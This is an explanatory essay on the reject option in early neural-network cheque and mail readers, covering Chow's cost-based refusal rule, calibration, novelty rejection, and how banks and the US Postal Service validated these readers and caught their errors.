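# From cheque readers to general AI models: which safety practices of early neural networks survived, and why

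## What the early systems did, and how a machine decides not to answer

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts many numerical weights until the network's outputs match the answers people have supplied. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, engineers built such networks for a few commercial jobs: reading the amounts on bank cheques, reading postal codes on envelopes, and recognizing a few spoken words on the telephone. Each was a narrow system, meaning one built and tested for a single stated task. A digit reader, for example, could only take in a picture of a digit and return one of ten answers.

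A foundation model, or general model, is a large network that its developer trains on broad data, mostly text but often images and sound too. Customers then use it for many tasks the developer never listed. Today's chat assistants run on such models. They can do some new jobs and some that earlier systems did, such as reading a scanned form or transcribing a telephone call.

Three questions apply to both kinds of system: how the system was validated, who monitors it and what its fallback is. Validation means establishing, before launch, that the system meets its requirement on data like those it will receive in use. Monitoring means measuring its errors, its refusals and the changes in its inputs once it is running. The fallback is what takes over when the system cannot handle a case or the whole service fails. It may be a person, an older system or an earlier version of the same one.

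Neural networks that read handwritten digits were already rejecting some of them in the late 1980s. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a reader trained and tested on digits from ZIP codes (American postal codes) on real mail. It rejected a small percentage of the digits as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported 1% errors and about 9% rejections for a network doing the same job on digits from the US Postal Service. That network read about nine in ten digits correctly and rejected most of the others instead of misreading them.

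Engineers call this arrangement the reject option. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. Three rates, which add up to 100%, describe the system's performance: the shares of inputs it answers correctly (the read rate), answers wrongly (the error rate) and refuses to answer (the reject rate).

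### Whether this was safety engineering

The makers of these systems mostly wrote about cost and quality. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation and later at IBM, was typical. Chow wrote two papers on character recognition, in 1957 and 1970, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The 1957 paper proposed measuring the consequences of a machine's decisions as a loss, possibly a "loss in dollars", and named undetected errors as the most serious concern in designing a reader. In this account, an undetected error is bad because it causes a greater loss than a refusal.

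By at least one careful definition, what the early cheque and mail readers did was not yet safety. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, draws on the wider engineering literature to define safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, where an unwanted event counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing meet that threshold, but choosing a news site's top story and classifying speech sounds for transcription do not. Varshney adds that the low-stakes uses also tend to run at enormous scale, with plenty of data for training and testing, so their operators face fewer surprises. Cheque and mail readers look harmless on both counts, since the stakes are low and data is plentiful. A misread cheque leads to a wrong entry and an annoyed customer, and somebody can correct it.

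Yet the same paper lists the reject option among the standard safety strategies, under the name "safe fail", beside electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers and the dead man's switches on trains. The early readers therefore had a safety mechanism, though mostly they did not have a safety problem. Calling their makers' practice safety engineering is a judgement made in hindsight, and it seems to describe the mechanism fairly but misrepresent the motive. The stakes also depend on the use rather than the program, since a speech recogniser that takes down a shopping list may take down a dosage next week.

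### Chow's rule

A machine that may refuse to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Chow's 1957 paper, which dealt with numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, gave a rule based on penalties for errors and refusals. Chow's 1970 paper restated the rule and worked out what it implies for errors and refusals. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the rule to the 1970 paper, and most authors cite that year.

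Suppose the right answer for an input $x$ is one of $n$ classes, say the ten digits, and that for each class $i$ the machine knows the probability $p_i(x)$ that $i$ is the right one. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs $c_e$, and a rejection costs $c_r$, which is less than $c_e$. If the machine answers $i$, it errs with probability $1 - p_i(x)$, so its expected cost is

$$(1 - p_i(x))\,c_e .$$

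This is smallest for the class with the highest probability. Call that probability $p$. The only remaining choice is between giving the top answer, at an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, and refusing, at a certain cost of $c_r$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

This rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss for each input, so no other rule using the same probabilities can have a lower average loss.

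Suppose a bank pays a clerk 5 cents to key in an amount and loses 1 dollar on every misread. The threshold is 1 − 0.05/1 = 0.95. If the machine is 97% sure of an amount, answering costs 3 cents on average, less than the clerk. If it is 90% sure, answering costs 10 cents on average, so the cheque should go to the clerk. The machine should refuse more often when clerks cost less or misreads cost more. If a misread cost 10 dollars, for example, the threshold would rise to 0.995.

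With a threshold of 0.95, the least certain answer the machine gives has a 5% chance of being wrong. Most answers are much less likely to be wrong than that, so fewer than 5% of all answers are wrong. Chow proved the general result that the error rate can never exceed $c_r/c_e$.

### Trading errors against refusals

Moving the threshold up turns some errors into refusals. Unfortunately it turns some correct answers into refusals as well, and the exchange gets worse the further one goes. An invented batch of 1,000 cheques shows how. Say the machine is 99.9% sure of 700 of them, 98% sure of 150, 90% sure of 80 and only 60% sure of the last 70, and say these figures can be trusted. With the same costs as before:

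| Threshold | Refused | Misread (expected) | Read correctly (expected) | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 39.7 | 960.3 | 39.70 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 11.7 | 918.3 | 15.20 |
| 0.95 | 150 | 3.7 | 846.3 | 11.20 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 0.7 | 699.3 | 15.70 |

The first 70 refusals remove 28 errors, or one error for every two and a half cheques sent to a clerk. The next 80 remove 8, or one for every ten, and the 150 after that remove only 3, or one for every fifty. Since an error costs as much as twenty refusals, the second step is worth taking but the third is not, so the cost is lowest at 0.95.

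Chow showed that this pattern is general. As the reject rate of the best possible system rises, its error rate falls steeply at first and then more slowly. On a plot of error rate against reject rate, the slope at any point is $-c_r/c_e$ for the costs that would make that point the best choice. The better the features separate the classes, the fewer inputs the system has to refuse to reach a given error rate. Chow's own example has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves lie four standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give an error rate of 2.3% with no refusals, and a threshold of 0.95 reduces it to 0.3% by refusing 10% of inputs. If the centres are only two standard deviations apart, the error rate with no refusals is 16%, and the same threshold brings it below 1% but refuses two thirds of inputs. A reject option can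 therefore make a poor recogniser reliable as well as a good one, but the poor one will answer far fewer inputs.

There is a further result in the 1970 paper that matters for monitoring. Nobody had to look at a single cheque to fill in the column of misreads above: the expected errors follow from the confidence scores alone. Chow put this as an integral. Writing $t$ for $c_r/c_e$, and $R(t)$ and $E(t)$ for the reject and error rates,

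$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s\,dR(s),$$

so that anyone who records how the reject rate changes with the threshold can calculate the error rate. Finding real errors takes human inspection, which Chow called extremely costly and time-consuming, whereas a machine can count its own refusals for nothing. The catch is that the calculation inherits every fault in the probabilities. Chow accordingly suggested a second use for it, which was to measure the trade-off curve by hand once, compare it with the calculated one, and treat any gap as a sign that the model of the data was wrong.

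*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to set a threshold without starting from costs. One is to fix the share of inputs that the machine must answer (its coverage) and minimise the errors among them. The other is to fix a tolerable level of error and answer as many inputs as possible. Commercial buyers tended to think in these terms. Bank cheque readers had to read at least 50% of cheques with at most 1% errors, a standard that fixes both coverage and error.

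Recent papers usually report errors as a share of the inputs *answered*, while the rates defined above are shares of all inputs. At the 0.95 threshold, the invented bank's machine refuses 15% of cheques and misreads 0.37% of all cheques, or 0.44% of those it answers. That difference is small, but for a machine that refuses half its inputs, the error rate among answered inputs is double the rate among all inputs.

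### What the rule assumes

Chow's rule is optimal if its assumptions hold. It assumes a fixed and complete list of answers, with probabilities over $n$ classes, one of which must be right. Digit reading, with its ten classes, meets this condition as long as the mark in the box is a digit. Summarising a contract does not, because countless different summaries would be acceptable.

Somebody must also know the cost of each kind of error and of refusing to answer. Assuming that all errors cost the same is only a convenience, and the 1957 paper did not rely on it. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. The machine then calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and of refusing, and picks the lowest. This is easy once the costs are set, but the result depends on who sets them. A bank that counts only its own bookkeeping costs will choose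 a lower threshold than its customers would. For cases where nobody can supply the costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting the share of refusals in each class instead.

The assumption that the probabilities are right causes most of the trouble. Suppose the machine reports 97% confidence on a group of cheques but reads only 90% of them correctly. It will answer them all, at a real cost of 10 cents each, when a clerk would have done the job for 5. Agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration, and early networks were not automatically calibrated. In theory, a network trained to output one for the right class and zero for the others approximates the class probabilities if it has enough capacity and enough representative data. In practice, the raw outputs of a typical network need not even add up to one,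 as Denker and LeCun (1990) pointed out in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. To fix this, they treated the trained network as a preprocessor and estimated the probabilities from its outputs in a separate statistical step. Language models have a related weakness in abstention, the decision not to answer, because they tend to overestimate their own competence, as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*.

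*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) weakens this objection considerably by observing that the rule needs to know only which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Estimation errors therefore do harm when they move an input across the threshold. For a cheque reader, the threshold is near the top of the scale, where telling 97% from 93% takes a couple of hundred hand-checked cases with scores in that region. The errors may also differ from class to class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off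 once the probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class.

The reject option worked even with networks whose scores were not probabilities, because the scores did not have to be accurate in themselves. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), notes that it is often enough for the scores to rank the inputs correctly. An engineer can run the system on a sample of inputs with known answers, sort them by score, and set the threshold where the errors above it fall to a tolerable level. That threshold is reliable only as long as live traffic resembles the sample, so the method depends on validation where the theory had depended on accurate probabilities.

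Last, somebody has to handle the rejected cases. In Chow's account they go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and $c_r$ is the cost of that handling, which should include the clerks' own mistakes. If they mistype one amount in a hundred, and each mistake costs the same dollar, a refusal costs 6 cents and the threshold drops to 0.94. The rule also assigns the same cost to every refusal, however many arrive at once, which is reasonable for a keying room with spare desks but wrong for one with a week's backlog. Cheques can wait a few hours for a clerk, but *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) observes that handing cases to a person suits only applications with long enough time scales, and that a system that acts within milliseconds can at best stop in a reasonable manner.

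### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A machine may be likely to err for two different reasons, and Chow's rule deals with one of them, ambiguity. When a scrawl is halfway between a four and a nine, the network splits its probability between the two, even though it was trained on plenty of both. Neither reaches 0.95, so the scrawl goes to a clerk. Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection. They trace it to classes that overlap in the features the machine is given and to a model too simple to draw the true boundary between them. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem.

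If the same network receives an image of a coffee stain, it still has to divide its probability among its ten outputs, none of which means "not a digit". The division need not be even, and the network may well classify the stain as a zero with 99% confidence. Refusing an input because it is unlike anything in the training data is called novelty rejection, and a threshold on the top probability cannot be relied on to do it.

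Chow's bell curves show why. If the two centres are at 0 and 4, in units of one standard deviation, a measurement of 12 lies eight standard deviations beyond the nearer centre, where neither class should ever produce anything. But the measurement is so much less improbable under the second class than under the first that the second receives a probability of practically one, and the machine answers with more confidence than it would at 4. The arithmetic is right if the input must belong to one of the two classes. That assumption has failed here, and the score gives no sign of it. Varshney makes the same point about classifiers in general. Distance from the boundary between classes is a sensible measure of confidence where training examples are dense, but it is fairly meaningless where there are none, so the safe course for rare combinations of features is always to send the case to a person.

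To catch such inputs, a system needs a model of what its normal inputs look like. Most standard classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, learn only the probability of each answer given the input, not how common the input is. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the usual fix, a separate filter that rejects inputs too far from the training data before they reach the classifier. A single model of inputs and answers together could in principle handle both kinds of refusal, but it is hard to estimate well when there are many features.

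A working system can receive unfamiliar inputs for several reasons. The training set may have left out a rare case, a scanner may break, someone may construct an input to deceive the machine, or the inputs may drift as habits and printed forms change. Testing before launch does little to catch most of these problems. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that evaluating a reject option requires test data containing examples of the kind one hopes to reject. A sample of last year's cheques contains many badly written fours but no examples of next year's new cheque design, so the only way to find out how the machine handles that design is to watch it after launch.

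## Reading bank cheques: the AT&amp;T and NCR system and its French rival

American banks in the 1990s paid people to type the amount of each cheque into a computer. Machines could read the account number almost perfectly, because banks print it in magnetic ink. The amount was harder to read because customers filled it in themselves, by hand or with an office printer. Boxes on the cheque would have made people write more clearly, but banks refused to print them, as Palacios, Gupta and Wang (2004) note in *Handwritten Bank Check Recognition of Courtesy Amounts*.

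A cheque reader could save a bank money by taking over even part of the typing. Banks considered a reader worth having if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% errors and send the rest to human operators. Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner report this requirement in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). They write such a performance as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong, so each figure is a share of all cheques. They also describe one of the first readers to meet the requirement on a realistic mix of cheques, which they developed with other engineers at AT&T. NCR, a maker of bank machinery, built it into its cheque-reading machines.

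A cheque carries its amount twice, in figures and in words. American banks call the figures the courtesy amount and the words the legal amount, because the words are the official value. The AT&T system read only the figures, for simplicity and speed. On personal cheques, the figures are easy to find because they are in a standard place, but hard to read because they are handwritten. Most business cheques are machine-printed and therefore legible, but they have no standard layout, and even a person sometimes has to search for the amount.

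### One cheque through the reader

*Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*, a later account by Bottou and LeCun, illustrates the process with a cheque for $3.45. Asterisks fill the space before the amount, and the warning "not to exceed $10,000.00" is printed elsewhere on the cheque.

The cheque reader first uses the layout and the distribution of ink to find rectangles that might contain the amount. It gives each one a penalty, which is close to zero if the rectangle's position, size and shape suit an amount. It keeps both the $3.45 and the $10,000.00 as candidates at this stage, because cheque numbers, dates and printed limits are also strings of digits, and often only reading them will show which string is the amount.

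The program then cuts each rectangle into characters. One method drops imaginary lines from the top of the image. When a line meets ink, it slides along the edge until it can go no lower, then cuts straight through. This separates two zeros that touch. Because a piece of ink may be a whole character or only part of one, the program keeps every possible grouping of the pieces, again with a penalty for groupings that look unlikely.

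A neural network called LeNet-5 then processes each group. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, so a slightly shifted or misshapen digit still matches. For each group it produces 96 penalties, one for each of the 95 printable characters on a keyboard and one for a class the engineers called "rubbish", which covers unknown symbols and badly formed characters. In the illustration, reading a shape as a 3 carries a penalty of 0.1, and reading it as a B carries a penalty of 23.6.

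The fourth step is a grammar of amounts, which discards every string of characters that could not be a sum of money. The string "$***3.45" passes, but a date does not. Many paths remain, each combining one rectangle, one way of cutting it and one label for each character. A path's total is the sum of its penalties, and a standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the path with the lowest total without listing them all. On this cheque the answer is $3.45. The printed limit is also a well-formed amount in clean type, so the system presumably rejects it mainly because of its position.

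The rubbish class solves part of the problem of the coffee stain, which a network with ten outputs has to classify as a digit. The cheque reader often had to process shapes that were not characters, because most ways of grouping the ink are wrong and produce half a digit or two digits run together. The engineers trained LeNet-5 to give these failed cuts poor scores as characters, so that the correct cut could score best. Bottou and LeCun explain that this works only if the scores for a single group need not add up to one. If they must, the network has to divide a total of one among the characters even when the group resembles none of them. The engineers therefore did not make each group's scores add up to one, and converted scores into probabilities only once, for the whole cheque.

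This amounts to novelty rejection for strange shapes from one known source, the cheque reader's cutting program. The engineers could use that program to generate as many examples as they wanted.

### Confidence in a whole amount

The cheque reader still has to decide whether to accept its best answer, and it can't do so from the total penalty. Penalties add up character by character, so a long amount tends to have a higher total than a short one, and a faint scan raises the penalty of every reading of the cheque. LeCun and colleagues call a comparison of raw penalties between two cheques "meaningless". The decision depends instead on how far the best reading's penalty is below those of the other readings of the *same* cheque.

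To measure this, the reader turns each path's total penalty $P$ into a weight, $e^{-P}$, which shrinks quickly as the penalty grows. The confidence in an amount $a$ is its share of all the weight:

$$\text{confidence}(a) = \frac{\sum_{\text{paths reading } a} e^{-P}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} e^{-P}}.$$

The top line includes every path that ends in the same amount, since two ways of cutting the ink may give the same figures. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, an earlier paper by three of the four authors, has a simpler version with only the best path on the top line. The bottom line covers every well-formed amount the reader has found anywhere on the cheque, and takes only one pass through the graph to calculate.

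Two invented cheques show how confidence depends on the gap between the penalties of competing readings. The best reading of the first is $12,450.00, with a penalty of 6, and its only serious rival has a penalty of 11. The confidence is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-11})$, or 99.3%. The best reading of the second is $7.00, with a penalty of 1, but $1.00 has a penalty of 1.5, so the confidence is only 62%. With a threshold of 95%, the reader accepts the first cheque and sends the second to a person, even though the second has the lower penalty.

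Scoring the whole amount also helps. If a system reads each of six characters with 99% confidence, and the errors are independent, its confidence in the whole amount is only 94%. A threshold applied to each character separately would not account for this drop.

The formula is weak because it compares only the readings the program has proposed. If the first step had missed the real amount on the $3.45 cheque and passed on only the printed limit, $10,000.00 would have had no serious competing reading, and the system would have scored it as almost certain. As with the coffee stain, no threshold reliably prevents this error.

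### The tests before launch

According to the earlier paper, the reader got 50% right, rejected 49% and misread 1% on a "natural" mixture of business and personal cheques, none of them used in training. This just met the banks' requirement. The paper does not give the sample size.

The 1998 paper gives a more detailed result for the easier kind. LeCun and colleagues ran the new reader and its predecessor on the same 646 business cheques, all of which the software had classed as machine-printed:

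| | Read correctly | Rejected | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous reader | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New reader | 82% | 17% | 1% |

Both readers misread 1% of cheques, which suggests that the engineers had set each threshold to hit that figure. The improvement was therefore in the rejections, which fell by nearly half. The paper attributes this to a bigger network, more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easier to tune.

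A sample of 646 cheques is large enough to show that the new reader answered more of them, since the difference is about 90 cheques, but it is too small to establish the error rate accurately. One per cent of 646 is six or seven cheques, and a reader that makes six errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. Showing that a reader with a true rate of 0.8% was under 1% would take a sample of roughly 5,000 cheques. The published figures are therefore good evidence of progress but rather weak evidence that the reader met the banks' limit, at least on this kind of cheque.

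In 1995, before any bank depended on the reader, outside firms compared it with other commercial products and found it superior. These firms were systems integrators, which assemble working installations from several suppliers' equipment. LeCun and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and do not name the competitors.

The first installation followed in June 1996. The earlier paper mentions one bank and millions of cheques a month, while the 1998 paper mentions several banks and millions a day. By 2005 LeCun estimated that the system processed a tenth of all cheques written in the United States. Americans wrote 42.6 billion cheques in 2000, according to a Federal Reserve notice in the *Federal Register* (2025), so a tenth of that total would have been nearly 12 million a day. None of the accounts explains how the banks measured errors once the machines were running.

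### What the requirement meant for a million cheques

Out of a million cheques, a reader at exactly 50/49/1 reads 500,000 correctly, sends 490,000 to operators and misreads 10,000. About 2% of the 510,000 amounts the machine accepts are therefore wrong, and the bank cannot tell which ones.

Gorski, Anisimov and colleagues (1999), in *A2iA Check Reader*, put a human operator's misread rate at close to 1%, about the same as that of the rival reader they had built at A2iA, a Paris company. If that rate held for American banks, operators typing all million cheques would make about 10,000 errors. With the machine, the bank would have the machine's 10,000 misreads plus the operators' mistakes on the 490,000 rejected cheques. The rejected cheques are harder to read, so operators should make at least 4,900 mistakes on them, and at most the 10,000 they would make on all million. The total would be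 between 14,900 and 20,000 errors.

On these assumptions, the bank roughly halved its typing and ended up with one and a half to two times as many wrong amounts. The requirement makes much more sense if the bank expected to find most of these errors afterwards than if every one reached a customer's account and stayed there.

The 1% error limit also counts all errors equally, so reading $3.45 as $8.45 is as bad as reading $1,000 as $7,000, though a bank would surely prefer the first error. A limit in dollars would have required higher confidence before the system accepted a large amount, in line with Chow's rule.

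### How banks caught the misreads

LeCun evidently expected the errors to be caught. The 2005 slides *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling* repeat the figures of 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong, and describe the 1% as "detectable later in the process". They do not explain how, but the way banks handle cheques suggests several answers.

One way to catch a misread cheque is to compare the machine's sum with the deposit total, which a business normally writes on a slip when it pays in a bundle of cheques. Say a shop pays in cheques for $84.00, $45.50 and $310.00, and writes $439.50 on the slip. If the machine reads the last cheque as $370.00, its sum is $499.50. The $60 difference shows that something is wrong but not which cheque is at fault, so a clerk looks at all three.

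This check is valuable because it does not depend on the network's confidence. A misread upsets the total even if the reader was 99.9% sure of it, so the check can catch a printed limit that was read as the amount. However, the customer may have added up wrongly, and two misreads may cancel out. The check also creates work, because if 1% of cheques are misread, about 18% of twenty-cheque deposits contain at least one misread and will usually fail to balance.

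Anyone who doubts the figures on a cheque can also check the amount written in words. Macha (2024), a payments association, explains in its training slides that the amount should appear twice to discourage alterations, a practice that long predates neural networks. The AT&T reader did not read the words, so it did not compare the two amounts itself.

Even when people read all the cheques, banks rarely let a single reading drive the whole process, because employees also misread and mistype amounts, as Palacios and colleagues observe. The neural network therefore took over one step in a process that already allowed for mistakes at that step. The existing checks deserve part of the credit for the safety record, and the network's 1% error rate should be judged with them in mind.

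Even so, correcting a misread cheque later costs more than rejecting it early, and *A system for processing handwritten bank checks automatically* gives this as the reason for tuning a reader towards rejection. Palacios and colleagues' system goes further than AT&T's in rejecting cheques. If its network rejects a shape, the program cuts the shape differently, and if it still cannot recognise the pieces, it rejects the entire cheque. This happens, for instance, with the "#" sign that some Brazilians write next to the amount.

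### A2iA and the use of both amounts

A2iA built the comparison of the amounts in words and figures into its cheque reader. Its first system, InterCheque, read both amounts on French cheques, handwritten or printed. In *A new A2iA bankcheck recognition system*, Gorski, Anisimov and colleagues (1998) then extended the approach to American cheques written in English.

Words are harder for a machine to read than digits, particularly in joined-up handwriting, but even a mediocre second reading is useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a program reads the amount in digits correctly on 90% of cheques and the amount in words correctly on 80%, and that the errors are independent. Both readings are then right on 72% of cheques and both wrong on 2%. Two wrong readings seldom give the same amount. If they do so one time in fifty, a program that accepts a cheque only when the readings agree will accept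 about 72% of cheques and misread 0.04% of all cheques.

Real errors are not independent. A bad scan spoils both amounts, and people who write illegible digits often write illegible words. A2iA's published misread rate, about 1%, is far above the figure in this example. That may be because the errors were not independent, or because its readers also accepted some cheques based on one clear amount.

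In 1999, Gorski and colleagues reported that the company's systems had a recognition rate of 80 to 90%, but with the reject option they accepted only 60 to 75% of cheques in production. The recognition rate is presumably the share they would have read correctly if they had answered every time. Rejecting a quarter or more of the cheques, including a fair number they had read correctly, reduced misreads to the human rate.

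A2iA used one design for its French, British and American cheque readers. It did not assume that a reader that worked in one country would work in another, so it gave each version a country-specific part and trained it on that country's cheques.

Two years later, Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin reported in *Industrial bank check processing* (2001) that CheckReader was in use at more than 100 large sites in five countries and handled over 10 million documents a day. It read 65 to 85% of them on average, and its misread rate was still 1%, the same as a human operator's. It also read deposit slips, which are one of the two inputs to the balancing check.

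The figures do not show that the French reader, at 65 to 85%, was better than the American one, at 50%. AT&T's 50% comes from a mix of business and personal cheques some years earlier, and the same technology read 82% of machine-printed business cheques. A2iA's range covers sites in several countries and documents other than cheques. It is also unclear whether A2iA's 1% misread rate is a share of all documents or only of those accepted. At a read rate of 65%, a misread rate of 1% of all documents would be about 1.5% of those accepted.

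Both products seem to have been well ahead of typical systems. Palacios and colleagues reported in 2004 that the complete systems banks had recently begun to install read 20 to 60% of amounts correctly and misread 1 to 3%. A system that read 20% correctly and misread 3% would get about one in eight of its accepted amounts wrong, though the two extremes may not belong to the same product.

### Cheque readers today

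Dedicated cheque readers are still in use, although cheques are disappearing. Americans wrote about 11 billion in 2021, roughly a quarter of the number in 2000, according to the *Federal Register* notice. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, used the notice to ask the public whether it should invest in the ageing systems its regional banks use to pass cheques between commercial banks, simplify them or largely wind them down. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) announced changes to "streamline and adjust" the service. A2iA's CheckReader survives as a component of another company's software. According to Tungsten Automation's *A2iA CheckReader* manual, the program still reads the words and the figures in independent processes and reports any mismatch.

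The Federal Reserve's guide for banks, *Check Image Analysis*, describes the reader as one stage of a longer process. Software extracts the amount in words and in figures, the payee and the date from an image of the cheque. It then checks the account details against the bank's records and looks for signs of forgery. Finally, the bank pays, returns or holds the cheque, or flags it for further work. Much of this effort now goes into detecting fraud, which the papers of the 1990s hardly mention. A forged cheque can be perfectly legible, so high confidence in the amount is not evidence that the cheque is genuine.

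If a misread gets through, the bank that finds the wrong amount reports an "encoding error", and the amount written in words decides what is correct. Under the Federal Reserve's *Encoding Error (ENC)*, a complete report made within six months leads to a correcting entry the same day. Between six months and a year, the Federal Reserve only supplies information and tells the bank to settle the matter directly with the other bank. On the form, the bank gives the totals of the bundle and of the whole shipment that contained the cheque, and the amounts listed just before and after it, which help staff find one item among thousands. In an example from the Federal Reserve's *Check Adjustments Frequently Asked Questions*, a cheque for $1,627.50 was recorded as $627.50, and the correction was an entry for the missing $1,000.

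The procedure is used often. Encoding errors are still among the most common reasons for such adjustments, according to training material from PaymentsFirst (2026), another payments association. These errors include both people's typing mistakes and machines' misreads, and the rules treat both alike. When it processes payments, the IRS, the American tax authority, also still has a second employee check what the first typed.

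Public documents are much less clear about how a bank should test a reader before buying it. The Federal Reserve's guide is voluntary and sets no read rate or error rate, and the rules on encoding errors apply to wrong amounts regardless of what produced them. Neither contains an equivalent of the old 50/49/1 threshold. A bank may well set such a figure in its supplier contract, as banks did in the 1990s, but outsiders cannot see it.

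Instead, the depositing bank is penalised after an error occurs. Under the Federal Reserve's *General Notes* on adjustments, it pays a fee each time the receiving bank reports a wrongly encoded cheque, even if the difference is only one cent. Other banks therefore check the reader's work without being paid for it. The depositing bank also learns how many misreads got past its own checks and can use the fee as the cost of each when it decides how many cheques its machine should refuse.

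## Sorting the post: test decks, error limits and remote keying centres

A bank may discover a misread cheque within hours, when a deposit fails to balance. A letter has no total to balance against, so if a machine misreads the ZIP code, the letter goes to the wrong town, and the first person to notice may be the carrier who tries to deliver it there.

The 1989 digit network was an early sign that machines could do this job. LeCun and colleagues used 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and 3,349 printed digits. They kept back 2,007 of the handwritten digits and 700 of the printed ones for the test. When the network had to answer every time, it misread 3.4% of the test digits, all of them handwritten. Getting errors down to 1% meant rejecting 5.7% of the test digits, or 9% when the test included only handwritten ones.

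The engineers accepted an answer only if the highest of the network's ten outputs exceeded one threshold, the second highest stayed below another, and the gap between the two exceeded a third threshold. They chose all three using the test digits, as the paper states, so the 9% is probably a little optimistic. Thresholds that suit one sample tend to do slightly worse on the next, and 1% of 2,007 digits is only twenty errors.

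The network caused few of the errors. About half came from an earlier step, in which software from Postal Service contractors cut the ZIP code into digits and sometimes broke a 5 in two. Another quarter arose because someone had mislabelled the digit. If these shares refer to the network's errors before any rejection, about 23 of the handwritten test digits had wrong labels, or just over 1%. A test with that many wrong labels can't show whether a machine meets a 1% limit.

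An error rate of 1% per digit is also too high for sorting mail, because a ZIP code has at least five digits. If rejections and errors occur independently for each digit, the network would accept all five digits of about 62% of codes. It would misread at least one digit in roughly one in twenty of those accepted codes, or about 3% of all codes, and those letters would be sent to the wrong place.

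### From a ZIP code to an address

An envelope also carries a street, a city and a state. The United States Postal Service (USPS) had used machines to sort printed addresses since the mid-1960s, but by the late 1980s its optical character readers still could not read billions of letters. The Remote Computer Reader made a second attempt at these letters. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the Remote Computer Reader used the same basic technology as the first machine but had more time to decipher each image.

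A manager at Lockheed Martin, which supplied the Remote Computer Reader, described the original procedure in Mailing Systems Technology. If the first machine could not read an address, it sprayed an identifying fluorescent barcode on the letter and put it in a tray. Meanwhile, the Remote Computer Reader tried to read the address from an image. About half an hour later, staff put the letter back through a sorter, which read the barcode and looked up the reader's answer. In 1995 the reader found an answer for 35% of printed addresses but only 2% of handwritten ones.

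Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo developed the software that improved handwriting recognition. USPS tried it in Tampa, Florida, in 1996, tested it at 20 sites late that year, and introduced it nationally in 1997. Saldarini's *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* quotes a USPS manager as saying there had been "a good bit of pressure to get it out before Christmas".

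The software first has to find the address, which is difficult because people write all over the envelope. It then looks for the city and state, the ZIP code and the street address until it can assign an eleven-digit code. A machine prints this code on the envelope as a barcode for every later sorting step. Hardly anyone writes all eleven digits, so the software has to get most of them from a database.

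That lookup also checks the reading. In *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, Srihari and Setlur describe how the program compares its reading with the official list of American addresses and rejects the letter if it finds no match. If the program misreads one digit of the ZIP code on a letter to 52 Elm Street, the wrong code probably belongs to a different town, and the match fails if that town has no 52 Elm Street. Like the comparison of words and figures on a cheque, this catches some misreads that a confidence score would let through. It can't catch a misread that produces another real address, such as reading 52 as 57 when there is a house at number 57.

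An address can also match more than one entry in the official list. Srihari and Setlur give the example of a letter to John Doe at 123 Main St, in a town that has both a 123 Main St N and a 123 Main St S. The list contains no names, so USPS planned to try a commercial database that would show where he lives. Many of the reader's other failures also had little to do with handwriting. Senders left out parts of the address, or the letter slipped inside a window envelope and hid a line.

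The role of a neural network in this process is to identify characters or words. In the 1989 experiment, other software found the ZIP code and split it into digits before passing them to the network. Public descriptions of the Remote Computer Reader do not specify which of its parts were neural networks, so its record is better evidence about the whole process than about neural networks.

### A test with a million envelopes

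USPS kept replacing the reader's software and needed to know whether each version was better than the last. Lawson, of USPS, and Setlur and Govindaraju, of the Buffalo laboratory, proposed a way to test this in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*. Their test was based on a test deck, a fixed sample of real envelopes for which people have established the correct answers. Setlur, Lawson and Govindaraju (2002) later described the work in a journal article, *Large scale address recognition systems*.

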